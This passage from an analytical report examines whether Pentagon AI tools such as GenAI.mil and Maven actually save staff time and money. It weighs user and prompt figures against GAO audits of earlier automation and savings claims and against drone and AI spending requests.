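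That limit is far too high, partly because drafting is only one stage of the work. GAO found that the Pentagon's legislative affairs office could take three to six months just to identify the reports Congress wanted and assign them. Some organisations disputed a quarter or more of their assignments, and staff copied the same information by hand from one tracking system to another. A model that writes a draft in minutes would not fix these problems. Some of the remedies were much simpler than AI. For example, two congressional committees began sending the Pentagon spreadsheets of the reports they had requested.

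The Pentagon didn't collect good data on how much time its reports took. The cost printed on a report's cover leaves out the work of coordinating and reviewing it across the department, so even a real saving would be difficult to confirm afterwards.

The interviewer asked Michael about hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and compared the rules for AI to those for a web browser. He added that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training, which is about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million staff he said were using AI. The browser comparison is weak because someone who finds a false claim online still has to decide to put it in a report, whereas a model may write it into the draft itself. Congress uses these reports to write laws and set budgets, so a wrong number in one could be expensive, even if the report was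 cheaper to produce.

### An hour a week for 1.7 million people

Reports to Congress are a tiny part of the Pentagon's office work, so a larger example is fairer to the savings claim. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). If each user saved one hour a week for 46 weeks a year, the total would be 78 million hours, or about 43,000 staff-years of 1,800 hours. At $150,000 per staff-year, that time would be worth $6.5 billion a year, enough for more than two destroyers.

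Each assumption could be wrong:

- **The number of users:** The 1.7 million may include people who tried the portal once. But Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from September, so it is not obviously too high.
- **The hour:** One hour a week is cautious if AI works as well as its sellers hope. Rogelberg cites analysts who found that it saves workers up to an hour a day, though they saw little or no gain in productivity overall.
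- **Checking:** If people spend 20 minutes of each saved hour checking, the total falls to about 29,000 staff-years and $4.3 billion.
- **The cost of a post:** The figure of $150,000 is close to the White House's estimate for an officer. If all the users were enlisted, at a little over $90,000 each, the value would be about $3.9 billion.

The Pentagon also has to subtract the cost of the software and training from any savings. That cost could rise, since AI companies have been offering federal agencies discounts that may not last.

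The $6.5 billion is a nominal value, and it becomes cash only if posts are cut. An hour a week is one-fortieth of a person's working time, so a team of eight saves a fifth of a post. Managers cannot cut a fifth of a post, and they cannot easily combine it with a fifth of a different job at another base. Many of the users are either contractors or service members, and the number of service members depends on end strength.

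The Pentagon could still save some of this money without laying anyone off. According to GAO, it hired about 93,000 civilians in an average year before its 2025 hiring freeze, so 43,000 posts is less than half of a normal year's hiring. Managers could leave a post empty when someone resigned and AI had taken over enough of the work. Doing this for a tenth of the 43,000 staff-years would save about $650 million a year. But people don't necessarily resign where AI has saved the most time, and a faster budget office doesn't help a hospital that has lost a nurse.

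Posts can also disappear before automation saves any time. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said the Pentagon had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme, and that a short-staffed team had to write a report to Congress. He told them to use GenAI.mil, and a week later they told him the report was their best in five years. If they were right, AI helped the team cope with having fewer people. But the money came from the resignations, so the Pentagon would have saved it regardless of the report's quality.

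### When saved time is the gain

The best reply to this is that armed forces do not exist to save money. Glassman said that GenAI.mil does drudge work and frees service members' hours for training and other important tasks. If a company commander saved five hours a week on paperwork, she could spend them on the rifle range with her soldiers, who would shoot better even though the Army's budget stayed the same.

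This is a good argument, and the examples closest to combat are even stronger. Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Michael wants AI to help write military orders in an hour instead of several weeks. In a war, that speed could be worth far more than the planners' salaries. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the Pentagon is also testing AI agents on the paperwork for authorising new software. If the agents work, units could get the software months earlier.

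These savings in elapsed time don't necessarily save staff-hours, though. A targeting staff that finishes in hours instead of weeks may use the time to plan more strikes, with the same number of people working just as hard. A commander may want this, but it doesn't free anyone for other work.

The reply works less well for the office staff who make up many of GenAI.mil's users. A civilian contract specialist can't do soldiers' rifle training for them. She could use a free afternoon to clear a backlog of repair contracts, which might return ships to sea sooner, or to write a longer memo. An official who counts only the hours saved can't tell which she did.

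Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains. He compared the task to measuring what people gained by moving from typewriters to personal computers. He is right that no single number could measure that, but some effects were easy to count. Offices came to employ far fewer typists, for example, though managers took over some of the typing, so the typists' salaries overstated the saving. The Pentagon could count similar things now, such as training days, overdue repairs or the number of unfilled posts in offices that use AI heavily.

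Supporters of the savings claim also must not count the same hour twice. If all 43,000 staff-years went into training and planning, the armed forces might be much better prepared, but the Pentagon would still pay everyone's salary and have none of the $6.5 billion to spend on destroyers.

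## What automating military work has done to workloads

The US armed forces automated a good deal of work before GenAI.mil opened, and auditors have checked some of the results. In several cases the tools did part of what officials had promised, but their users stayed as busy as before.

Software can speed up repairs without reducing the number of mechanics needed. For example, a workshop that does 100 repairs a month at 16 hours each needs ten mechanics working 160 hours each. Software that cuts a repair to 12 hours would free two or three of them. But the workshop would still need ten if it took on 133 repairs a month, or if it kept doing 100 and staff had to spend 400 hours a month correcting the software's data.

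### GenAI.mil's users and hours

The Air Force's Personnel Center, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes Hegseth's promise that the GenAI.mil portal would let every member of the workforce be "more efficient and impactful". Use has grown. Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, said that 80,000 people were using AI in December 2025 and 1.5 million by 12 June 2026 (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). In September James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026). That same week Graham reported another official's figure of more than two million users in one week.

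These figures are inconsistent. The number of people reported to have used the portal in one week is higher than the number reported to have ever used it, and Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", three times Mazol's half a million. Officials may be counting different things, but they have not explained what. The starting point is also uncertain, because Mazol's figure of 80,000 was for the start of Trump's second term, eleven months before the portal opened.

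The number of prompts, or requests typed into a model, is more revealing. AFCEA (2026), an association for military communications specialists, cites Hegseth's June figures of more than 1.3 million users and 77 million prompts. That is about 59 prompts per user in half a year, or an average of two or three a week for someone who joined on the first day and four or five for someone who joined in March. Saving an hour a week at those rates would require each prompt to save between 13 and 26 minutes. Drafting a long memo might save that much, but rewording an email will not. The heaviest users presumably send most of the prompts and may save a lot of time, in which case many of the others save almost none.

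The Pentagon appears to have published no measurement of the hours saved. Its AI office says users report that some tasks have dropped from months to days, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). The same article describes GAMECHANGER, a tool that searches more than 50,000 defence policy documents, as cutting months of research to hours. Few people spend months of full working days looking up policy, so the staff-hours saved must be far fewer than these comparisons suggest. Hudgins, a commissioned officer interviewed by AFCEA, estimated that an officer's administrative chores take two to three hours a day and said the portal was "chipping away" at them, but did not estimate the time saved.

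The US military's AI chatbot portal has no published error rate. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* (2026) describes mixed early reviews. Users liked the portal for memos, slides and award paperwork, but some officials doubted its results because of hallucinations and bias. Google's model checks its answers against stored search results, and some service members feared this would bring in errors from the web. The Pentagon did not reply to a request for comment.

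Michael said in June that the department does case studies of how people use AI. These studies could supply the missing numbers. An office could time fifty memos written with AI and fifty without, then ask a reviewer who does not know which is which to mark the mistakes.

Growth has also created the work of matching the size of each model to its job. Stanley, the AI chief, told Harper's conference that "we don't have the capacity" in computing power, and that the department must do this matching to hold down costs.

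### Forecasting when parts will fail

The Pentagon spends about $90 billion a year on keeping ships, aircraft and vehicles ready for combat. Mechanics usually replace a part on a fixed schedule, when it may have years left, or wait until it breaks. Predictive maintenance uses sensors and data analysis to estimate when a particular part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it shortly before then. In 2002, the Pentagon told the services to start using it. GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that they had made limited progress and that none regularly replaced parts based on forecasts.

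Where units did try it, the reported results were good. The Army credited it with preventing four serious aircraft accidents. The Navy said it had cut by about 80 per cent the incidents in which a lack of oxygen or cabin pressure impaired the crews of F/A-18 jets. The gains in labour were more modest:

| Equipment | Effect on labour | Cost avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Army CH-47 Chinook helicopters | 6,237 hours moved to more urgent work | $24 million |
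| Army UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters, over six years | 5,324 hours moved to more urgent work | $215 million |
| Eight Air Force C-5 cargo aircraft, in under two years | 84 hours of unplanned maintenance eliminated | $1.2 million |
| Marine amphibious assault vehicles, after 18 months | Maintenance hours down 69 per cent | No figure |

The maintenance hours saved on the Black Hawk come to about three staff-years, the equivalent of half a mechanic's time each year. Even at $100 an hour they would be worth only about $530,000, so nearly all of the $215 million saving must have come from elsewhere. Part of it was probably spare parts, which the Army said cost it 16 per cent less. The C-5 saving works out at more than $14,000 for each hour of maintenance avoided, far more than any mechanic earns. The only large labour saving is the Marines' 69 per cent, which comes from a trial.

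GAO also found that the services had issued temporary exemptions from their own policies so that units could spend the time saved on maintenance backlogs in other equipment. This is a sensible use of mechanics' time and improves readiness, but the Army still has the same number of mechanics.

The services had already cut their mechanics. Federal Times' *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn’t the military using it more?* quotes GAO's finding that the number of uniformed maintainers fell by about 29,000 between 2007 and 2021. Predictive maintenance cannot explain the drop, since the services were hardly using it. If anything, the cuts slowed its adoption, because overworked mechanics were reluctant to learn a new system.

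Nobody can say precisely how much the forecasts save. The DoD Inspector General (2022) found that there was no standard way to record which parts mechanics had removed because of a forecast. In January 2026, seven of GAO's sixteen recommendations were still open, six of them about measuring or reporting results. The Navy had built a dashboard for this purpose, but the Army did not expect to settle its measures until 2027.

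### The F-35's logistics system

Lockheed Martin built the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to handle much of the maintenance paperwork for its F-35 fighter. ALIS tracks parts, helps manage supplies and repairs, and warns when an aircraft should not fly. One of its aims was to shrink the "logistics footprint", the people, parts and equipment that have to travel with a squadron.

GAO (2020) visited five American F-35 locations. At four of them, squadrons needed more people than planned to support ALIS. The fifth was a test site that did not need the same kinds of staff. Users at all five said the system was faster than it had been five years earlier, but they also kept some data outside it, partly because they did not trust the data in it.

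Most of the problems came from electronic records. Many F-35 parts come with a file that tracks how much life they have left. If the file is missing or wrong, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly, even when mechanics know that the part is sound. Of 263 spare parts that reached one location in June 2018, 213 had no file. Users at one location reported up to 400 such problems in a week. Their squadron leaders commonly let an aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty or missing files, so officers had to make an extra decision about whether a jet could fly, which ALIS was meant to settle.

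Crews at one base estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking by hand what ALIS should have recorded, according to Bloomberg's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*. That is the work of three to six people. Predictive maintenance took six years to save about as many hours on the Army's Black Hawks. In 2019, the Pentagon's own testers complained that ALIS "requires excessive time from support personnel", as quoted in Military.com's *Watchdog* (2020).

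These findings are six years old, and the Pentagon was already planning at the time to replace ALIS with a system called ODIN. ALIS predates today's AI models, which handle messy text much better, but even they could not have determined how many flying hours a part had left if the supplier never sent the file. The AI agents that Hegseth wants for administrative work will run into the same problem wherever the Pentagon's records are poor.

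### Smaller crews on Navy ships

From 2003 to 2012, under a policy it called "optimal manning", the Navy cut its ships' crews first and expected the work to fit the smaller crews. An earlier GAO report, also called *Military Readiness*, found that crews on cruisers and destroyers shrank by about 16 per cent between fiscal 2001 and 2009.

Some of the reduction in crew sizes came from assuming that sailors work longer. Navy Times (2017) reports that the Navy raised the standard workweek from 67 hours to 70 in its crew size calculations. A ship with 20,100 hours of work a week needs 300 sailors at 67 hours each but about 287 at 70, so the Navy could cut about 13 posts without reducing the work. The calculations also left out the growing workload in port, where fewer crew members share it.

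Personnel costs fell on most classes of ship, but rising maintenance costs offset the savings and maintenance backlogs grew, according to GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017). In a separate article on the crews, GAO (2017) put the increase in maintenance costs at tens of millions of dollars and reported that the condition of the ships got worse. John Pendleton, speaking for the auditors on the podcast *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), called it a case of "no-such-thing-as-a-free-lunch". The Navy restored some of the posts but kept the 70-hour week, and GAO found that some sailors were working more than 100 hours a week.

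In the summer of 2017, the destroyers *Fitzgerald* and *John S. McCain* each collided with a merchant ship, killing 17 sailors in total. According to Navy Times (2021), sailors from other ships were steering the *McCain* without training on its controls. GAO said the collisions made under-crewing, fatigue and gaps in training more urgent problems, though it did not blame the collisions on small crews alone.

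Optimal manning was only partly about automation, so it is weak evidence about what machines can do. It is more useful as a warning that an office would repeat the Navy's mistake if it cut posts because AI should have saved time, without checking whether it did.

### Aircraft with nobody on board

A drone has no pilot on board but needs a large staff on the ground. In December 2011, the Los Angeles Times reported an Air Force estimate that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people. The larger Global Hawk needed 300, while an F-16 fighter needed fewer than 100 for a mission.

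The comparison favours the F-16 because its missions usually last only a few hours. But the Predator's endurance is also why it needed so many people. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave or training. The pilot and sensor operator fill two of these seats. If ten more people at a time watch the video and pass on what they see, the patrol needs another 42 staff. Mechanics and the crews who handle take-off and landing are additional.

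The Air Force's figure is now 15 years old, and newer software may have lowered it, but the workload clearly grew. Commanders could watch a road all day without risking a pilot, so they did, and the hours of video increased until analysts could not keep up. Robert Work created Project Maven to solve that problem.

### Twenty people where two thousand worked

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studies the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In these exercises, soldiers practise the whole process of striking a target, from finding it and checking that it is lawful to firing live rounds at a practice target. Maven highlights images for analysts to review, then routes each strike request through the people who have to approve it. Without Maven, much of this work is manual.

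With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the American cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell drew on more than 2,000 staff, and many people consider it the most efficient in US military history.

Taken at face value, that is a hundredfold gain, but the comparison leaves out a good deal:

- **The war:** The Iraq cell worked in a real campaign, whereas the corps was training. An enemy who hides, jams and shoots back creates work that an exercise may not.
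- **The contractors:** At least 21 companies helped to build the system, and perhaps as many as 70. Their engineers sat beside the soldiers in exercises and deployed with them abroad, and another firm tested the software continuously. If each of the 21 companies had only five people on the project, they would outnumber the cell by five to one.
- **The twenty years in between:** Satellites, networks and digital maps all improved after 2003, so AI cannot take credit for the whole gain.
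- **The price:** Some companies worked before they had a contract, or at a loss. A later customer may have to pay for that work.
- **The measure:** Probasco does not give the number of targets, their accuracy or the time each took, so readers cannot check what "matched" means.

Accuracy matters for staffing as well as safety. In tests, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, while the corps's analysts identified 84 per cent. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm did worse when the weather changed, and they sometimes switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. They could do that because they still knew how to judge the images themselves. A corps that kept only enough people to supervise the software would have nobody to take over when it failed.

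The gain looks large even with generous allowances. If the fair comparison were 200 people against 1,000, the corps would still need only a fifth of the staff. It is less clear that commanders want to use the gain to manage with fewer people. Army leaders hope that units can make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike and which to leave. If the cell's 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

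### More than 13,000 targets in Iran

The 2026 campaign against Iran could have shown whether the gain holds in a real war, but officials have published figures only for output, counting more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry put the opening tempo at over twice that of 2003. If 20 people with Maven could do what 2,000 did in 2003, about 40 could have kept up with the opening of the Iran campaign. Central Command has not said how many people worked on targeting, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number fell.

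Accounts conflict on which part of the work the software did. Michael said in June that target lists were still being made "independent of AI", by a group of people who were very good at it (DefenseScoop). He said AI advised on when to strike a target that someone else had chosen, based on the weather, the position of American and allied forces and the risk of hitting those forces. By Kane and Chaudhry's account, Claude helped to generate the targets as well as rank them.

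In Michael's account, the people who choose targets are all still at work and AI has given them a new planning tool. In Kane and Chaudhry's account, AI took over part of that job and commanders used the gain to strike more. Neither account describes the software freeing anyone for other duties. More strikes also create more work afterwards, because analysts have to assess the damage from each one, which means 340 assessments a day at a rate of 340 strikes.

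Maven's use has spread. According to a headline on Harper's page, it had more than 100,000 users in September, five thousand times the size of the 18th Airborne's cell. Most of these users will not choose targets, but they all need training and support.

### Why work moves instead of vanishing

Economist Avi Goldfarb and political scientist Jon Lindsay offered an explanation in *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in *International Security*. They treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using the information one has to fill in information one lacks. Examples include naming the vehicle in a blurred photograph and estimating when a gearbox will fail. When predictions become easier to make, people make more of them. To make those predictions useful, they then need more good data and more human judgement about what to do with the answers.

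Suppose an analyst takes 30 minutes to find a target and a staff officer takes 10 minutes to decide whether to strike it. A headquarters that handles 100 targets a day needs about 67 hours of work. If software cuts the finding to one minute, the same 100 targets take about 18 hours. But if commanders then ask for 364 targets a day, the work is back to 67 hours. Deciding now takes more than nine-tenths of that time, up from a quarter, so the headquarters has too many analysts and too few officers trained to reject a target.

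Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that AI can replace people in some work. They expect it to work best where the data are good and everyone agrees on the aim, as in some routine administration and logistics. Where the aim is clear but the data are poor, automation is premature, and ALIS is a fair example. Where the data are good but the choices are hard, people and machines have to work together, as with Maven at its best. War makes both conditions harder to meet, because enemies corrupt data and political aims shift.

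Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before ChatGPT, and models now draft plans, weigh options and recommend one, which looks a lot like judgement. This probably shifts to machines some work that the two would have left to people, especially in offices. It changes targeting much less. A model can recommend striking a building, but an officer still has to decide how many civilian deaths the target is worth, and answer for the decision if the model was wrong.

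Their argument also does not show how much work will remain. That depends on how much more work people want done once each piece becomes cheaper, which varies by task.

### British civil servants and civilian programmers

Civilian studies have measured some effects of AI on workloads that the Pentagon has not. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. After three months they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, the Government Digital Service reported in 2025. Saving that much time, more than two hours a week, would be an excellent result for GenAI.mil.

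The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial over the same months, with 1,000 licences. As well as using staff's own reports, evaluators compared people doing set tasks with and without Copilot. Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better, though they saved very little time on the emails. They made slides faster but worse, and they were slower and made more mistakes when analysing data in Excel. Evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. The groups they watched were small, so the results for single tasks are only indicative, but they suggest that a self-reported average can hide tasks on which the tool makes work slower or worse.

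Surveys of companies suggest the same. Rogelberg cites one from April 2026 in which more than half of the workers had bypassed their AI tools and done the work by hand, and only 9 per cent trusted AI with complex tasks. The software company that ran the survey sells help with adopting new software, so it benefits from reporting that workers struggle with it.

Even in programming, where AI should help most because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, the gains shrink before they reach users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. Software releases rose by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. If coding activity rose by the full 180 per cent, each release took more than twice as much of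 it as before.

People still have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade someone to use it, and these steps may not have become much faster. Some of the extra code may also have been for software that nobody wanted. Either explanation should worry officials who count prompts or agents, because the 100,000 agents that Pentagon staff had built by April are more like lines of code than finished products.

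### Which tasks released people

None of the military cases shows the Pentagon employing fewer people because a machine took over their work. The closest is the use of Maven in exercises, but that freed nobody for other work because the Iraq cell had disbanded long before.

Automation came closest to freeing people in tasks where there was more material to search than they could review and somebody could check each result quickly, such as spotting vehicles in satellite images or identifying gearboxes about to fail. But the armed forces nearly always have more targets to look for and more repairs waiting, so they used the time for those. Automation helped least in jobs that need someone present at all hours, such as drone patrols, and in jobs that depend on poor records, such as F-35 maintenance.

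Routine paperwork is the most promising area for freeing staff, because people outside the office decide how much of it there is. An office with spare time cannot process more pay claims than people submit. Outside demand can grow, though. The number of reports to Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. But if AI cut the work on each report from 200 hours to five, Congress would have to request 56,000 a year to keep the same staff busy, which is more than anyone would read.

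If checking the AI's draft brought the time per report back up to 100 hours, 2,800 reports would use up the whole saving. Congress increased its demands by more than that proportion between 2000 and 2020, and AI played no part in the increase. Whether drafting with AI frees anyone for other work therefore depends heavily on how long the checking takes, which the Pentagon has not published.

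## Whether savings reach other military capabilities

Even where AI shortens a task, it frees resources only if the time or money saved goes to a ship, a missile or a unit elsewhere. The Pentagon appears to have published no figure for the money AI has saved, so nobody can trace where any savings went. But it has announced large savings from earlier efforts to cut its operating costs, and GAO has checked several of those claims.

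### What auditors found when they followed the money

In the 1990s the armed services reported $29 billion in cost reductions from better ways of buying weapons. GAO's *Acquisition Reform* (1997) examined how much of this would be available for new equipment in the near term. Only $7.2 billion, a quarter of the total, fell between 1995 and 2002, and most of the rest fell in earlier or later years. Programme managers spent much of the $7.2 billion on other needs of the programmes that had saved it.

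GAO also checked whether costs had fallen in 33 of the 63 programmes that had reported reductions, allowing for inflation and changes in the number of weapons. On average, costs had risen by 2 per cent. They might have risen further without the reforms, but GAO concluded that few funds would be available for other programmes.

Congress later told the Pentagon to save at least $10 billion on headquarters, administration and support between fiscal 2015 and 2019, and the Pentagon estimated that it would save $13.1 billion by 2021. GAO's *Defense Efficiency Initiatives* (2017) found that estimate unreliable. The Pentagon's own staff had called $5.3 billion of it "not auditable", partly because nobody had established what the offices cost before the cuts. In 2018 the Pentagon reported that it had missed the $10 billion target. When GAO asked for the analysis behind that report, officials provided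 none and said they saw limited value in improving old estimates.

The next claim was larger, and it stood up better. The Pentagon reported $37 billion in savings for fiscal 2017 to 2021, and GAO's *Defense Reform* (2020) took a closer look at 27 of the initiatives behind that figure. Auditors could generally find the savings in the Pentagon's budget documents, so the money had at least moved on paper. They could not judge whether the decisions were sound, because the Pentagon had recorded so little of its reasoning:

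| What a good estimate explains | Initiatives with some information | Initiatives with none |
|---|---|---|
| Economic assumptions, such as inflation | 9 | 18 |
| Other options that officials considered | 10 | 17 |
| What it cost to make the saving, or what the Pentagon gave up | 3 | 24 |

Some of the savings only delayed spending. The largest in the sample, $542.8 million, came from postponing or cancelling construction projects for the military health system, and the Pentagon will still have to pay for any it builds later. Another $315 million came from late contracts and deliveries for a Navy landing craft. Officials had also listed $25 million from work on missile-warning satellites as a saving in civilian personnel management.

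Savings from AI could be lost or miscounted in the same ways. An office that drafts contracts faster may use the gain for its own backlog, as the weapons programmes did. If the Pentagon did not time its office work before GenAI.mil opened, later estimates of the savings will have no baseline. An official who counts the hours saved but leaves out the cost of licences, training and checking will repeat the fault GAO found in 24 of the 27 initiatives.

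The Pentagon claimed savings of $37 billion over five years from reform across the department. That is $7.4 billion a year, or roughly 1 per cent of its budget at the time. If each GenAI.mil user saved an hour a week, the time saved would be worth $6.5 billion a year. Even if AI turned all of that time into cash, the annual saving would be slightly less than the Pentagon claimed from its reforms.

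The Pentagon has since improved its methods. The online summary of GAO's *Defense Reform* says that in October 2022 the department adopted a standard way to define, track and report improvements, including those that save money, and then set up a software platform to monitor them. In January 2023 officials were still compiling the first responses, and GAO wanted to see the analysis behind any savings they claimed. If officials entered AI projects in that system with their full costs, outsiders could check the savings claim far more easily.

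### Moving $50 billion without automation

A defence secretary can also fund new priorities by taking money from old ones. In February 2025 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would pull 8 per cent, or about $50 billion, from "nonlethal" programmes in the budget he had inherited. He said "That's not a cut" and called it refocusing and reinvesting existing funds (Olay, *Hegseth addresses strengthening military by cutting excess, refocusing DOD budget*). His list of protected areas included nuclear modernisation, submarines, missile defence, drones, cybersecurity, and core readiness and training.

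If $50 billion was 8 per cent of the money he was willing to move, that money came to about $625 billion, so he had protected roughly a quarter of the budget. The $50 billion is also nearly eight times the most that an hour a week on GenAI.mil could be worth. It required only a decision that some programmes mattered less than others, without any new technology. The announcement did not show what each programme lost or gained, and Congress makes the final decision on most large transfers. Still, the plan is the clearest recent case of the Pentagon trying, without AI, to do what Groen hoped AI would make possible.

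### The civilians who left in 2025

Hegseth's cuts to the civilian workforce came with a similar promise. He wrote that they would bring "increased resources in the areas where we need them most", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). By the start of 2026 the Pentagon had 78,375 fewer civilian employees than a year earlier, a fall of 9.9 per cent. GAO published the monthly counts:

| Date | Civilian employees |
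|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | 793,155 |
| 1 September 2025 | 771,171 |
| 1 October 2025 | 730,372 |
| 1 December 2025 | 727,652 |
| 1 January 2026 | 714,780 |

GenAI.mil opened in the second week of December. By 1 December, 65,503 people had already left, 84 per cent of the year's total, so the portal cannot have replaced them. It probably had little effect on the December departures either, since employees could arrange months earlier to retire at the end of the year. Older software may have helped some offices cope, but the Pentagon did not select people to leave based on whether software had taken over their work.

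The hiring freeze accounts for about three-quarters of the fall in the Pentagon's civilian workforce. In an average year, the Pentagon hires roughly as many civilians as leave. In 2025 it hired about 59,500 fewer than usual, and about 19,300 more than usual left. The freeze also held back offices that wanted more staff. The agency that audits defence contractors asked repeatedly between March and August for permission to hire auditors, whose work can save the Pentagon money.

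GAO looked at 12 parts of the Pentagon and found that the analysis behind their cuts might not always have considered all seven effects that the law lists, such as workload and readiness. Pentagon personnel officials said the hiring freeze needed no such analysis because the law did not apply to it. The lists of people who wanted to resign also contained errors. Applicants had to reply "Resign" to an email, and about 550 Army employees said officials had counted them by mistake. Some parts of the department, including the Navy, understood that they had to abolish a post for every application, even one they had refused.

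These cuts did save money. The Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget request included about 48,400 fewer full-time civilian posts than the year before. At $150,000 each, that would save about $7.3 billion a year. But about 46,200 people left through the two resignation programmes, which put them on paid leave first. If the leave averaged five months, it cost the Pentagon about $2.9 billion, or two-fifths of the first year's saving.

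Some of the remaining money may have bought weapons, but $7.3 billion is hard to trace in a budget that grows by much more than that in a year. Eight of the 12 organisations told GAO that the cuts had brought measurable benefits, and nine reported problems, including strain on the remaining staff. The Pentagon had no plan to study the results until GAO recommended one.

### The bill for autonomy

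The Pentagon has to weigh any savings against what it spends on AI and the machines that use it. Its largest funding request in this area is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which buys drones and other uncrewed systems. The group replaced Replicator, a programme announced in 2023 to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap drones. By 2025 Replicator was making little progress and had no permanent home or steady funding, according to Defense One (2026).

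The new group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it for 2027, according to a budget document examined by DefenseScoop (2026). That is more than the $52.8 billion requested for the whole Marine Corps (The Cipher Brief).

The Pentagon's planned increase in drone spending is smaller than the 240-fold figure suggests. An official told Task & Purpose that the request combines money for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and some of that money would presumably have appeared under other headings before.

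Most of the drone money also depended on Congress passing a bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some spending laws by a simple majority. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) puts $53.6 billion of the request in that category, leaving only about $1 billion for the ordinary yearly bills.

| Stage | Money for the group |
|---|---|
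| Received for fiscal 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for fiscal 2027 | Up to $54.6 billion |
| House committee's bill | $1 billion |
| Senate committee's draft, November 2026 | An additional $3 billion |
| Enacted for fiscal 2027 by early December 2026 | No full-year sum |

The House figure comes from MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and the Senate figure from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. If the Senate's $3 billion is in addition to the $1 billion in the ordinary request, the group would get about $4 billion, which is less than a tenth of what the Pentagon wanted but almost 18 times what the group had.

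Neither bill had become law by early December. A stopgap law was keeping government spending at roughly 2026 levels until 11 December (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January, which rules out a Republican-only bill. The White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded this but still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defence spending bill, expected a total closer to $1 trillion (Beinart, *Coons*, 2026).

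Smith (2026) reports in *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* that, according to Emil Michael in June, the Pentagon would put cheap drones first if the money did not come and consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to pay for them. Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for drones in October (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Groen expected automation to free money for other weapons, but under Michael's plan, cuts to other weapons would help pay for automation. That could still be the right choice if the drones did the same job better, but the case for them would then be military and would not depend on savings.

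### Software, computing and the costs officials miss

The reconciliation request also included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, equal to seven years of GenAI.mil savings under the most optimistic assumption. The comparison is a little unfair, because the Pentagon would use the computers for intelligence and targeting as well as office work. Now that reconciliation has failed, officials will have to find the money elsewhere or rent the capacity.

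Savings from office software first have to cover the cost of the software. The Army's $5.6 billion contract with Salesforce comes to $560 million a year if the Army spends the full amount, so the software would have to make about 3,700 posts unnecessary to pay for itself in cash. Accenture's $821 million data platform would have to save about 5,500 staff-years. Savings on this scale are possible in a department with 700,000 civilians, but they are less certain than the costs. Both systems might still be worth buying for other reasons, such as better data for commanders.

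GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies, and officials said that AI-related costs were hard to understand. One reason, according to GovWin IQ's *Federal AI Investments in the FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a commercial summary of GAO's report, is that agencies may underestimate the price of AI by leaving out cloud services and computing power.

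Leaving out costs that fall on other budgets can change a decision. Suppose an office pays $200,000 a year for an AI tool and closes two posts that together cost $300,000 a year, saving $100,000. If the tool also adds $150,000 in computing charges to another office's budget, the Pentagon loses $50,000, yet the manager who bought the tool will report a saving in good faith. Where suppliers charge by the amount of computing, the loss grows as the tool is used more.

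The Pentagon can track AI costs better than it does now. GovWin IQ notes that the Maven team studied what its AI cost over time and used the results to estimate the cost of the whole programme. GAO recommended that all four agencies collect and share such lessons, and they agreed. In April, none was doing so systematically.

Most of these costs also recur each year. The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that "one-time infusions of cash" could not by themselves improve munitions, drones or readiness. Similarly, a single large payment can build an AI data centre, but the Pentagon then has to pay for its electricity, staff and replacement chips out of each year's budget.

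### Cheap interceptors against cheap drones

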